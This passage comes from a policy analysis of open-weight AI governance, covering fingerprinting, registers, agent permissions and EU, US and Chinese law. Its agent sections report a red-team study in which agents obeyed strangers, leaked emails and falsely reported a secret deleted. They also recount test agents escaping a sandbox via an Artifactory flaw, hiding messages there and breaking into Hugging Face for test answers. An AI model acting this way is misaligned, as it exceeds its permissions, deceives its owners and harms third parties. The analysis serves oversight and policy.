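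These rates are good enough for suggesting a model's parent but not for automatic takedowns. Suppose a host checks 10,000 models, 100 of which descend from a banned one. A test that finds 85 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce 99 false matches, more than half of its total. For the same reason, a match would be weak evidence on its own in a dispute over who caused harm.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint, for example by training the model to give a strange answer to a secret question. The fingerprint often survives ordinary fine-tuning. But Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten recent schemes and found that a dishonest host trying to hide a model's origin could defeat all of them while keeping the model useful.

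Watermarks mark the output instead. The software that picks each token slightly favours some tokens over others, and a detector looks for that pattern in the text. This suits a company that runs its own model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use software that doesn't add the pattern. Developers can train a watermark into the weights, but later training may weaken it.

Fingerprints are therefore most useful for repairing the records of people who aren't hiding anything. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes this use and describes how to check each parent model and its derivative for conflicting licences, such as when the derivative drops the parent's use restrictions. Fingerprinting doesn't have to be perfect for repairing records, because the uploader can correct a wrong guess.

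### Free copying or a register

Free redistribution has large benefits. It lets volunteers compress models to run on cheap computers, and it keeps a model available if its developer goes bankrupt or loses interest. It also protects users from depending on one host. People in China generally can't reach Hugging Face, but many of the same models are on ModelScope, a Chinese site. The drawback is that no one knows who has a copy, so warnings don't reach everyone and a bad release stays in circulation.

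A government could require people to register models before passing them on, but this would be unworkable if it covered every model. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2.1 million models that Xu and colleagues counted would keep about 200 officials busy for a year, and nearly all of those models are harmless. Hobbyists would stop sharing their work or move to foreign sites, and the people the register was meant to catch wouldn't sign up.

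A register of only the largest original models would be cheap, because few organisations can train them. Developers of the most capable models already have to notify the European Commission. Each entry could list the hash of every official file, the licence, known flaws and a contact. Hosts could use the register to recognise official copies and pass on warnings, and buyers could check which model a product is based on.

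Whether to register derivatives of those models is a harder question. Removing a large model's safeguards is cheap, which is a reason to keep track of altered versions. But an official register would add little to a host's own records, since anyone willing to register a derivative would presumably also tell the host which model it came from. Governments should start by requiring large hosts to ask uploaders which model theirs is based on and to keep the answers. Individuals could then share models without official permission, as long as they said what they had copied or changed. If a model turned out to be dangerous enough to justify a ban on distributing altered versions, hosts could use their records to find the ones whose uploaders had been honest.

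## Who may connect a model to tools

A model by itself can only produce text. It can write a command to delete a company's customer records, but the command has no effect unless other software runs it. The deployer installs that software and decides what it can access. The developer of an open-weight model has no part in this decision and can't reverse it later.

### From text to action

An agent is a program that uses a model to work towards a goal by taking actions. The program lists the tools in the prompt, briefly describes each and gives a fixed format for requesting them. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The model outputs the name of the order-lookup tool and the order number. The program recognises the format, looks up the order and adds the result to the prompt. The model runs again on the longer prompt and produces either another request or an answer for the customer.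 The tools might include a browser, a database, a payment system or a command line, which can run almost any program on the computer.

The deployer's software can block any of these requests, which makes it a much stronger control than the prompt. The model receives the deployer's instructions, the customer's question and the text of any email or web page as one stream of tokens, so a sentence in a stranger's email can act as an instruction. Writing "never delete anything" in the prompt only makes deletion less likely, whereas giving the agent an account without permission to delete prevents it, unless the software has a flaw.

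When an agent runs on downloaded weights, only the deployer, or someone who controls the computer or the tools, can stop it.

### What the deployer decides

The deployer starts by choosing the tools. An agent that answers questions about opening hours doesn't need a command line. Some tools give more access than they seem to. For example, an agent with an email account can receive password-reset links for other services.

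The agent also needs credentials, the passwords and keys that prove who is making a request. Lending it an employee's password is easy, but the agent can then do everything the employee can, and the records won't show which of them did what. The deployer can instead give the agent its own account with fewer rights, and can cancel that account without locking the employee out.

That account may let the agent only read data or also change it. An agent with read-only access to private records can still leak them if it can send messages.

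The deployer can require a person's approval for some actions. This works best for rare and serious actions, because someone who approves two hundred requests a day will probably stop reading them. The approver should see the exact command, since the agent's description of it may be wrong.

Isolation limits the damage if the other precautions fail. The deployer can run the agent on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable and can contact only a few addresses. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the open-source agent program OpenClaw can, by default, reach every file, credential and service on the computer where it is installed.

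Logs should record each request and its result, and be stored where the agent can't edit them. They are useful as evidence after an accident. Limits on spending and on actions per hour cap the damage a mistake can do while nobody is reading the logs.

The deployer needs a way to stop the agent and undo what it did. Cancelling the agent's credentials is more reliable than telling it to stop. Keeping old versions of files makes edits reversible, but nobody can take back a leaked medical record, so approval is often more important for sending information than for changing it.

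In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert argues that settings like these are more than engineering details, because they determine who can still prevent harm.

### One database, three settings

Suppose an online shop with 50,000 customers wants an agent to update addresses from the about 150 change-of-address emails it receives each day. Something goes wrong at 5 p.m. on Friday, perhaps because a fraudster has hidden instructions in an email, and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later.

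The shop could give the agent the administrator's password. It could instead give the agent an account that can read any customer's record but change only addresses, limited to 100 reads and 20 changes an hour. Or it could let the agent see only the record of the customer who wrote in, and draft a change for a clerk to approve. In that case the shop's software sends customers a fixed confirmation, so the agent can't send them text of its own.

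| | Administrator's password | Limited account | Drafts for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most records leaked by Monday | 50,000 | 6,400 | None |
| Most records damaged by Monday | 50,000, plus any backups the password opens | 1,280 wrong addresses | None, as nobody is there to approve |
| Can the shop restore them? | Perhaps not | Yes, if it keeps the old addresses | Nothing to restore |
| Worst working day after that | The same | 2,400 leaked, 480 wrong addresses | 150 wrong addresses, if the clerk approves everything unread |

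If the shop used the administrator's password and wrote "change only addresses" in the prompt, the largest possible loss would still be the one in the first column.

The limited account takes no staff time, while approving 150 drafts at a minute each takes a clerk two and a half hours a day. The shop could also tighten the limited account to ten reads an hour. That allows 240 reads a day, enough for its 150 emails, and would reduce the largest weekend leak from 6,400 records to 640. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent make ordinary changes on its own and send a clerk only the suspicious ones, such as a new address for a customer with an expensive order waiting, because restoring the old address doesn't bring back a parcel that has already gone to a thief.

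These figures are based on the assumption that the agent stays within its permissions. The evidence from 2026 includes cases where agents did a lot of damage with the access their owners had given them, and cases where agents exceeded that access.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, separate from personal computers, with unrestricted use of the command line there. The agents could also send email, chat with strangers, and rewrite their own operating instructions.

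The most common problem was that the agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. The two Claude agents ran commands and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another researcher told Ash, a Kimi agent, that he urgently needed some emails, and Ash gave him a list of 124, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another Kimi agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the team had planted a fictional owner's private details. Jarvis refused to extract the social security number from an email, but when asked for the whole email, it provided the full text, including the number.

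Ash also destroyed its own email setup. A researcher had told it a secret and then asked it to delete the message, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. It proposed resetting the whole account and twice asked the researcher, rather than its owner, to confirm. After the reset, Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the agent's email by hand. So an approval step is of little use unless the software checks who is approving, and the deployer shouldn't take the agent's word that a job is done.

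The researchers were looking for failures and reported the most interesting ones, so the study doesn't show how often agents fail. The agents also resisted some attacks, such as a request to help fake an email's sender. The study isn't a fair comparison of Kimi with Claude either, since people asked the two groups for different things. But agents built on both models gave strangers access they shouldn't have had, so choosing a closed model wouldn't have solved the problem. Tighter permissions, such as software that released emails only to the owner's verified account, would have prevented much of the damage.

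### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was closed and unreleased. OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal research prototype it had never intended to publish. GPT-5.6 Sol, another closed OpenAI model, also took part.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack, and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They could install software packages through an internal copy of Artifactory, which fetched the packages from outside. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

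According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that made one of the company's computers run the attackers' code. From there the agents collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), citing OpenAI's account, reports that they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets inside OpenAI.

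OpenAI never permitted the agents to use the internet, but it gave them a program that was connected to it. A deployer should assume that a capable agent may reach whatever its tools can reach, including things it isn't permitted to use. This is a serious problem for the shop's limited account too. If the agent could exploit a flaw in the database software, its worst case would move from the second column of the table to the first.

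OpenAI also had warnings that it didn't act on. A team had seen agents using Artifactory as a makeshift message board in May, and some reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In one training run, agents had earned rewards after exploiting their surroundings, which may have made them more likely to do it again. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report lists a finding that the guardrails used in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but OpenAI had turned them off.

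California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its precautions. The two sides' accounts also differ on who noticed the attack. OpenAI said in July that its own security team had discovered the activity, but the complaint says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

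*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money and penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant. That is trivial for OpenAI, so the order would probably matter more. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during tests, but that is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI ignored its own warnings.

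These are still allegations. If they are true, keeping the weights private didn't protect Hugging Face, because the danger came from what OpenAI had connected the model to and how poorly OpenAI had contained it. A company testing an equally capable open-weight model in the same way would create the same danger. Private weights did help afterwards, since OpenAI could deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict access to it, which nobody could have done to a published model. The case is less useful for deciding how to divide blame between separate companies, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user.

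### Four rules for connecting agents

Under **free connection**, anyone could connect any model to any tool and would answer only for the harm that followed. This suits the many agents that sort their owner's photographs or read their owner's calendar. It works badly when other people bear the loss. If an agent leaks strangers' details, its owner may never hear from them and may be unable to compensate them.

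**Duties for sensitive tools.** A government could require limits, logs and human approval only when an agent can make payments, read health records or control machinery. Most hobbyists would be unaffected, and hospitals and banks could afford to comply. But a list of sensitive tools would miss some dangerous ones, such as a program that fetches software packages, which few legislators would think to include. A better rule would base the duty on what harm the agent could do to outsiders and whether anyone could undo it. A shop would then have to protect its customer database, but could let an agent rewrite its product descriptions freely.

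**Identification of agents.** Tool owners could ask every agent to show who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing technical standards let an agent prove it has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software would check before the agent acts. This would help when a deal between two companies' agents goes wrong. Like identity checks on hosts' customers, it would do less against attackers and would reduce ordinary users' privacy. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, so some of their requests would have seemed to come from a legitimate user.

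Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and a law could make that compulsory. Such a law would give deployers a strong reason to register their agents, because an unregistered agent could do very little. However, websites often can't tell an agent from a person, and a small charity has no staff to check. Blind people who use agents to fill in forms could lose access if their agent wasn't registered. Large platforms could also use the law as an excuse to shut out competitors' agents.

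The best approach is probably to let people connect models to tools freely for most purposes, place duties on deployers whose agents could seriously harm outsiders, and require identification for a few actions, such as large payments and bulk downloads of personal data. A bank should refuse to let an unidentified agent move £10,000, but a library can give its opening hours to any agent.

### What tool owners can still control

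Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can ignore all the deployer's duties. They can skip the logs, remove the approval step and let the agent run all night, and no official will know. Rules about connecting tools can therefore seem useless for open weights.

Private users can give an agent only the access they have themselves. They can let it delete their own files and spend their own money. To reach a stranger's bank account or a company's database, the agent has to go through a system that someone else controls, and the owner of that system can set conditions whether or not the user has followed any rules. A bank can hold the first payment to a new recipient for a day. An email provider can limit how many messages a new account sends. A shop can let customers see only their own orders. The owners can apply these measures without knowing whether a request came from a model, or which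 one.

For example, Hugging Face responded to the attack by closing the two flaws that had let the dataset run code, cancelling the stolen credentials, rebuilding the affected machines and tightening the rules on what could run there. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had attacked it.

This doesn't mean tool owners should carry the whole burden. Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff, and the agents still spent a weekend inside its systems. Many other tool owners are less well prepared, and a site that volunteers run in the evenings can't watch for intruders around the clock. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint also lists incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation, a German wiki and RubyGems, a repository of free software.

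Limits on individual accounts are also weaker against agents than against people, because one person can run hundreds of agents. If an attacker controls 100 accounts and each may read ten records an hour, the attacker can read 1,000. Tool owners therefore also need a limit on total unusual activity, and someone who will respond when activity reaches it. Hugging Face now alerts a member of staff within minutes of a serious warning, any day of the week.

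Buytaert compares regulating AI to drunk-driving rules, which apply to bars as well as drivers. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if the customer then hurts someone. A similar standard would be fair for tool owners. A payment company should have to act when a new account starts sending money to hundreds of strangers at three in the morning, but it shouldn't have to detect every agent.

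Tool owners can't prevent misuse when an agent doesn't depend on anyone else's tools or services. Someone can run an agent on a private computer to search stolen files they already have, or to write malicious software and test it on their other machines. For these uses, society has to rely on the limits of what the model could do when the developer published it, and on catching the person when they try to use the results.

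## What existing law requires of each party

Using a model to commit fraud or break into a computer is a crime almost everywhere, just as it would be without the model. The law is less clear about the developers, hosts, modifiers and deployers who made that use possible. The EU has the most detailed rules for these parties and partly exempts open models. American law leaves most of the question to judges in ordinary lawsuits. China has binding rules for companies that offer AI services to the public, but mostly guidance for those that publish weights.

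### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A set of weights is a model, and it becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a chat window. The provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, has four basic duties wherever it is based:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
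- tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A developer that releases a model openly can be exempt from the duties to document it and inform other firms. To qualify, it must publish the weights and basic information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A qualifying developer outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory because, as the Act's preamble says, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

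The exemption covers the developer's safety tests, which is odd because an open release doesn't reveal those either, and most firms that build on a model rely on what its developer publishes.

Many models that companies call open don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence fails if it allows only non-commercial use or adds conditions for companies with many users, so Llama's 700-million-user limit disqualifies it. A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model, though putting it on a public repository doesn't count as making money from it.

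The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models have all four basic duties and must also test the models against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

DeepSeek R1 falls below the training-compute threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B is above it. R1's base model uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, and R1's MIT licence meets the conditions for the exemption. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8×10^25 operations, so its provider would have the full duties even if its licence met those conditions. Both models came out before August 2025. According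 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, because of its capabilities or its reach. It will probably need this power for open-weight models, since developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing.

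Some systemic-risk duties make little sense after a model's weights are published. A developer can't protect weights from theft once anyone may download them, and the EU's voluntary code of practice ends that commitment at that point. The developer can also report only the incidents it hears about. Testing and risk assessment before release therefore matter most for open weights. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

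### What the EU requires of everyone else

A firm that builds a model into a product is usually the provider of an AI system under the EU AI Act. The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve banned practices or have transparency duties, so it still covers most systems that would concern a regulator.

Suppose a firm uses an open-weight model to build a tool that decides who gets a bank loan. This is a high-risk use. The firm will have to manage the tool's risks, including those from what the Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as Blycha and colleagues note. It will also have to document the tool, build in logs and make human oversight possible. The bank, as deployer, will have to follow the firm's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months.

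These duties aren't in force yet. The July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts. National authorities will do most of the enforcement.

The firm may struggle to get the information it needs. The Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and help they will provide. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, but that exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act would require DeepSeek to have a written agreement with every lender's software supplier that had downloaded R1, including those it had never heard of. Yet under the separate rules for open models, DeepSeek doesn't have to tell such firms what R1 can do. The lender's supplier will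 probably have to test the model itself.

The transparency duties mostly began to apply in August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must label AI-generated content with marks software can detect. Companies that publish deepfakes must disclose them. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers, so a hobbyist who runs a model at home has almost no duties under the Act.

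The EU's AI Act also doesn't give clear duties to a host that only stores weights, because its rules for distributors cover systems rather than models. The EU's Digital Services Act fills part of this gap. A host must let people report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and doesn't act promptly. These rules help when a model is itself illegal, but they don't cover a lawful model with a serious security flaw. No EU rule clearly requires the host to pass on a warning about such a flaw.

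### The ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission. Fines for banned practices can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

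The exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices, so a company that builds a nudification website on an open image model can't avoid the ban by publishing its code.

The Act's bans concern AI systems, so someone who uploads only the weights of a fine-tuned image model could argue that they supplied a model and left other people to build the system. A court might reject this argument if the model had no purpose other than a banned one. Britain's new offence covers files as well as services, so the argument doesn't arise there.

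Someone who makes such images for private use may also fall outside the ban, since the Act exempts private individuals from deployers' duties. Those cases are left to national criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize, by June 2027, publicly sharing sexual deepfakes without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. Whether it is a crime to make an image and keep it would still depend on each country's law.

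### When a European can sue over a faulty model

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people injured by a faulty model claim compensation. The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. A victim won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

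The directive excludes "free and open-source software" developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small model isn't subject to strict liability. But a company that builds the volunteer's model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work.

For example, a firm might sell a health app built on a free model. If a flaw in the model makes the app tell a patient to take ten times the right dose, the patient can sue the firm. The firm can't defend itself by blaming the model's developer, so it has a good reason to test the model. The rule seems fair, since the firm chose the model and earned money from it.

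It is less clear whether the patient could also sue a company that published the model for free. The directive defines supply to the market as commercial supply, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a free model can still count. Putting software on an open repository counts only if this happens in the course of a commercial activity. Supplying software in return for personal data generally counts, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

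Meta's position looks weak. Llama's licence isn't open source, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply to it, and Meta has also asked people for personal details before they download the weights. DeepSeek has a better argument, because it published R1 under the MIT licence and anyone can download it without giving personal details. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models, and the free release advertised that service. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software, treats an intention to make money from related services as a possible sign of commercial activity. If courts take the same approach here, most large companies' releases will count as commercial. That would be the better reading, since these companies publish models for business reasons, but no court has decided the point.

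Anyone who substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer and can be liable too. The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within the developer's control. Since a developer of open weights can't update other people's copies, courts may have to decide whether publishing a corrected version is enough.

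The directive is more generous to victims of crime than many laws are. If a product defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. For example, a medical device's manufacturer is still liable if a hacker causes harm by exploiting a flaw in it. But the victim must show that the product was defective, and a court may not consider an open-weight model defective merely because criminals can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

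The directive also excludes much of the damage from misuse. It entitles people to compensation for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged private property and lost personal data. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam can't claim under it, and neither can a company that hackers shut down. They would need to prove fault under national law, because the Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

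Victims sue in national courts under the national laws that implement the directive. If a country is late in passing its law, victims there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Manufacturers can't use a licence or any other contract to exclude this liability.

### Negligence and the criminal in between

The United States has no equivalent statute, so a victim usually sues under state tort law, the rules on compensating people for wrongs. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. As Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026), this duty generally applies to anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, so a developer still has it after giving the model away. The model itself can't be a defendant because it isn't a legal person.

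The developer's best defence is often that somebody else's crime caused the harm. If a gang strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the developer will argue that the gang's decision broke the chain of causation between the release and the death.

Courts have accepted similar arguments about dangerous products. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have made their product harder to turn into explosives. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeal court rejected the claim because the bombers had altered the product and their crime was too remote from its sale. An open-weight developer would probably cite this case first, since a model, like fertiliser, has many lawful uses and the gang had to modify it.

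Someone else's crime doesn't always end the defendant's responsibility, however. Courts often ask whether the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. In 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Boeing should have built stronger cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hijackings were foreseeable, and keeping intruders out was part of the doors' purpose.

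A model's refusals are more like the cockpit door than the fertiliser, because developers add them to stop misuse. The fertiliser companies could also argue that such bombings were rare. A developer that has trained its own model to help with hacking, to test how harmful it could become, can't easily claim that it didn't foresee someone else doing the same. Even if the misuse was foreseeable, the victim would still have to show that a careful developer would have acted differently, for instance by filtering the training data or withholding the weights, and that this would have prevented the attack. The victim may be unable to show that it would have prevented the attack if the gang could have used a competitor's model.

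Good safety tests carry some legal risk, since they create evidence of what the developer knew. But a large company would be unwise to test less, because failing to run tests that competitors run can itself be negligent. Tests that found little danger would also be the developer's best evidence that it took care.

### Is a model a product in America?

American product liability claims can be easier for victims than negligence claims. But Mukherjee and Chang point out that product liability traditionally covers commercial sellers of "tangible personal property", a category that a downloaded file fits poorly. Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopaedia to identify edible mushrooms. An appeal court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product and that the publisher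 had no duty to check them.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to an AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in building its technology into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on either point.

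Under the usual American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker helped integrate it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A developer whose engineers help a customer adapt a model could therefore be liable for defects caused by the adaptation. If the developer only published the weights and had no contact with the customer, it could be liable only for defects in the model itself. American law may therefore give developers a reason to avoid working with the firms that use their models, even when their help would make those firms' products safer.

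Deployers have less room to avoid responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. Blycha and colleagues cite both cases as examples of responsibility for automated conduct. Neither decision depended on who owned the model's weights, so using an open model would probably not have helped a deployer.

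A host that only stores weights may have the strongest legal protection of any party. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing an online service over information that somebody else provided, and an uploaded model is arguably such information. The argument is weaker for a host that runs the model, because its own computers produce the answers. No court has settled how the law applies to either kind of host.

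### State and federal statutes

California's S.B. 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a new model above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations must report on it.

The law requires more of developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover the security of unreleased weights, which shows that legislators expected some developers to release theirs.

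Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

S.B. 53's reporting duty works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. A developer running its own service may notice an attack in its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model will probably learn of a catastrophe from the news. The law doesn't require developers to look for misuse of published copies. Its threshold also excludes many open models, including DeepSeek R1, which would have needed about 30 times as much training compute to reach it.

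New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Consumer protection law covers smaller companies too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. A developer that falsely claims in its model card to have tested for biological risks could face a deception case, even if it charges nothing for the model. A developer that makes no claims faces less risk of such a case, so the law can discourage disclosure unless another law requires it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's consumer protection law, and may show how far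 such laws apply to how a company tests its models.

The FTC has been cautious about blaming a toolmaker for its customers' deception. In 2024 it accused Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews, of supplying the means to deceive people. Rytr settled, but in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the settlement order, reasoning that a tool's potential for misuse didn't make it unlawful. An open-weight developer could make the same argument more strongly, since it doesn't provide a service to the person who writes the reviews.

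The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires websites that carry users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't ban the models that generate these images, so police can use it against a person who posts an image but not against the person who trained the model and gave it to them.

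The Trump administration has tried to overturn state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and Congress has been unwilling to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Bills that would override some state laws were still circulating in the autumn of 2026. Developers have to obey a state AI law unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

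### China's binding rules and its guidance

A company's duties under Chinese law depend heavily on whether it offers a service to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that provide generated text, images or other content to people in mainland China, including through an API. They don't apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public there.

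In China, a provider is responsible for the content its service produces. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it. It must also restrict or end access for users who break the law, and keep records. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register the algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads enforcement with other agencies.

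These measures contain no exemption for open models. A company that downloads Kimi K3 and offers it as a chatbot in Shanghai has the same duties as Moonshot has for its own chatbot. But it is unclear whether publishing the weights counts as providing a service to the public, and a publisher has given up the control it would need to monitor users and correct the model, as providers must. Most leading Chinese developers also run public chatbots, so the CAC has plenty of influence over them anyway.

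Other binding rules also apply mainly to services. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content, and nobody may maliciously remove the labels or supply tools for doing so. That prohibition might cover someone who distributes a model altered to produce fakes without labels. A regulation on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026 according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), also applies to services. Amendments added an AI provision to the Cybersecurity Law from January 2026, as Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* reports, but the provision mainly sets out what the state will support and supervise, so it adds few obligations for developers.

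The rules on open weights are much softer. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance. The committee wants model developers, service providers and users to have separate safety responsibilities. It recognises that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that no repair can reach every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and leave outsiders little chance to check them.

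China's concern about open models predates this version. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing worry about their abuse in the previous year's standards work. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, TC260 has recommended that developers and open-source communities work together on rules for disclosing risks, banning certain uses and assigning security duties. This would give sites such as ModelScope a role that the AI Act doesn't give Hugging Face.

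The framework isn't a law. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces a television interview in which the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. The interviewer said the new version also specifies what people must not do when they download and use open models. A Chinese company would be unwise to ignore these prohibitions, even though breaking them isn't an offence in itself.

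Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safeguards, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports. Developers and hosts can only partly follow good advice about backdoors if there is no agreed way to test for them.

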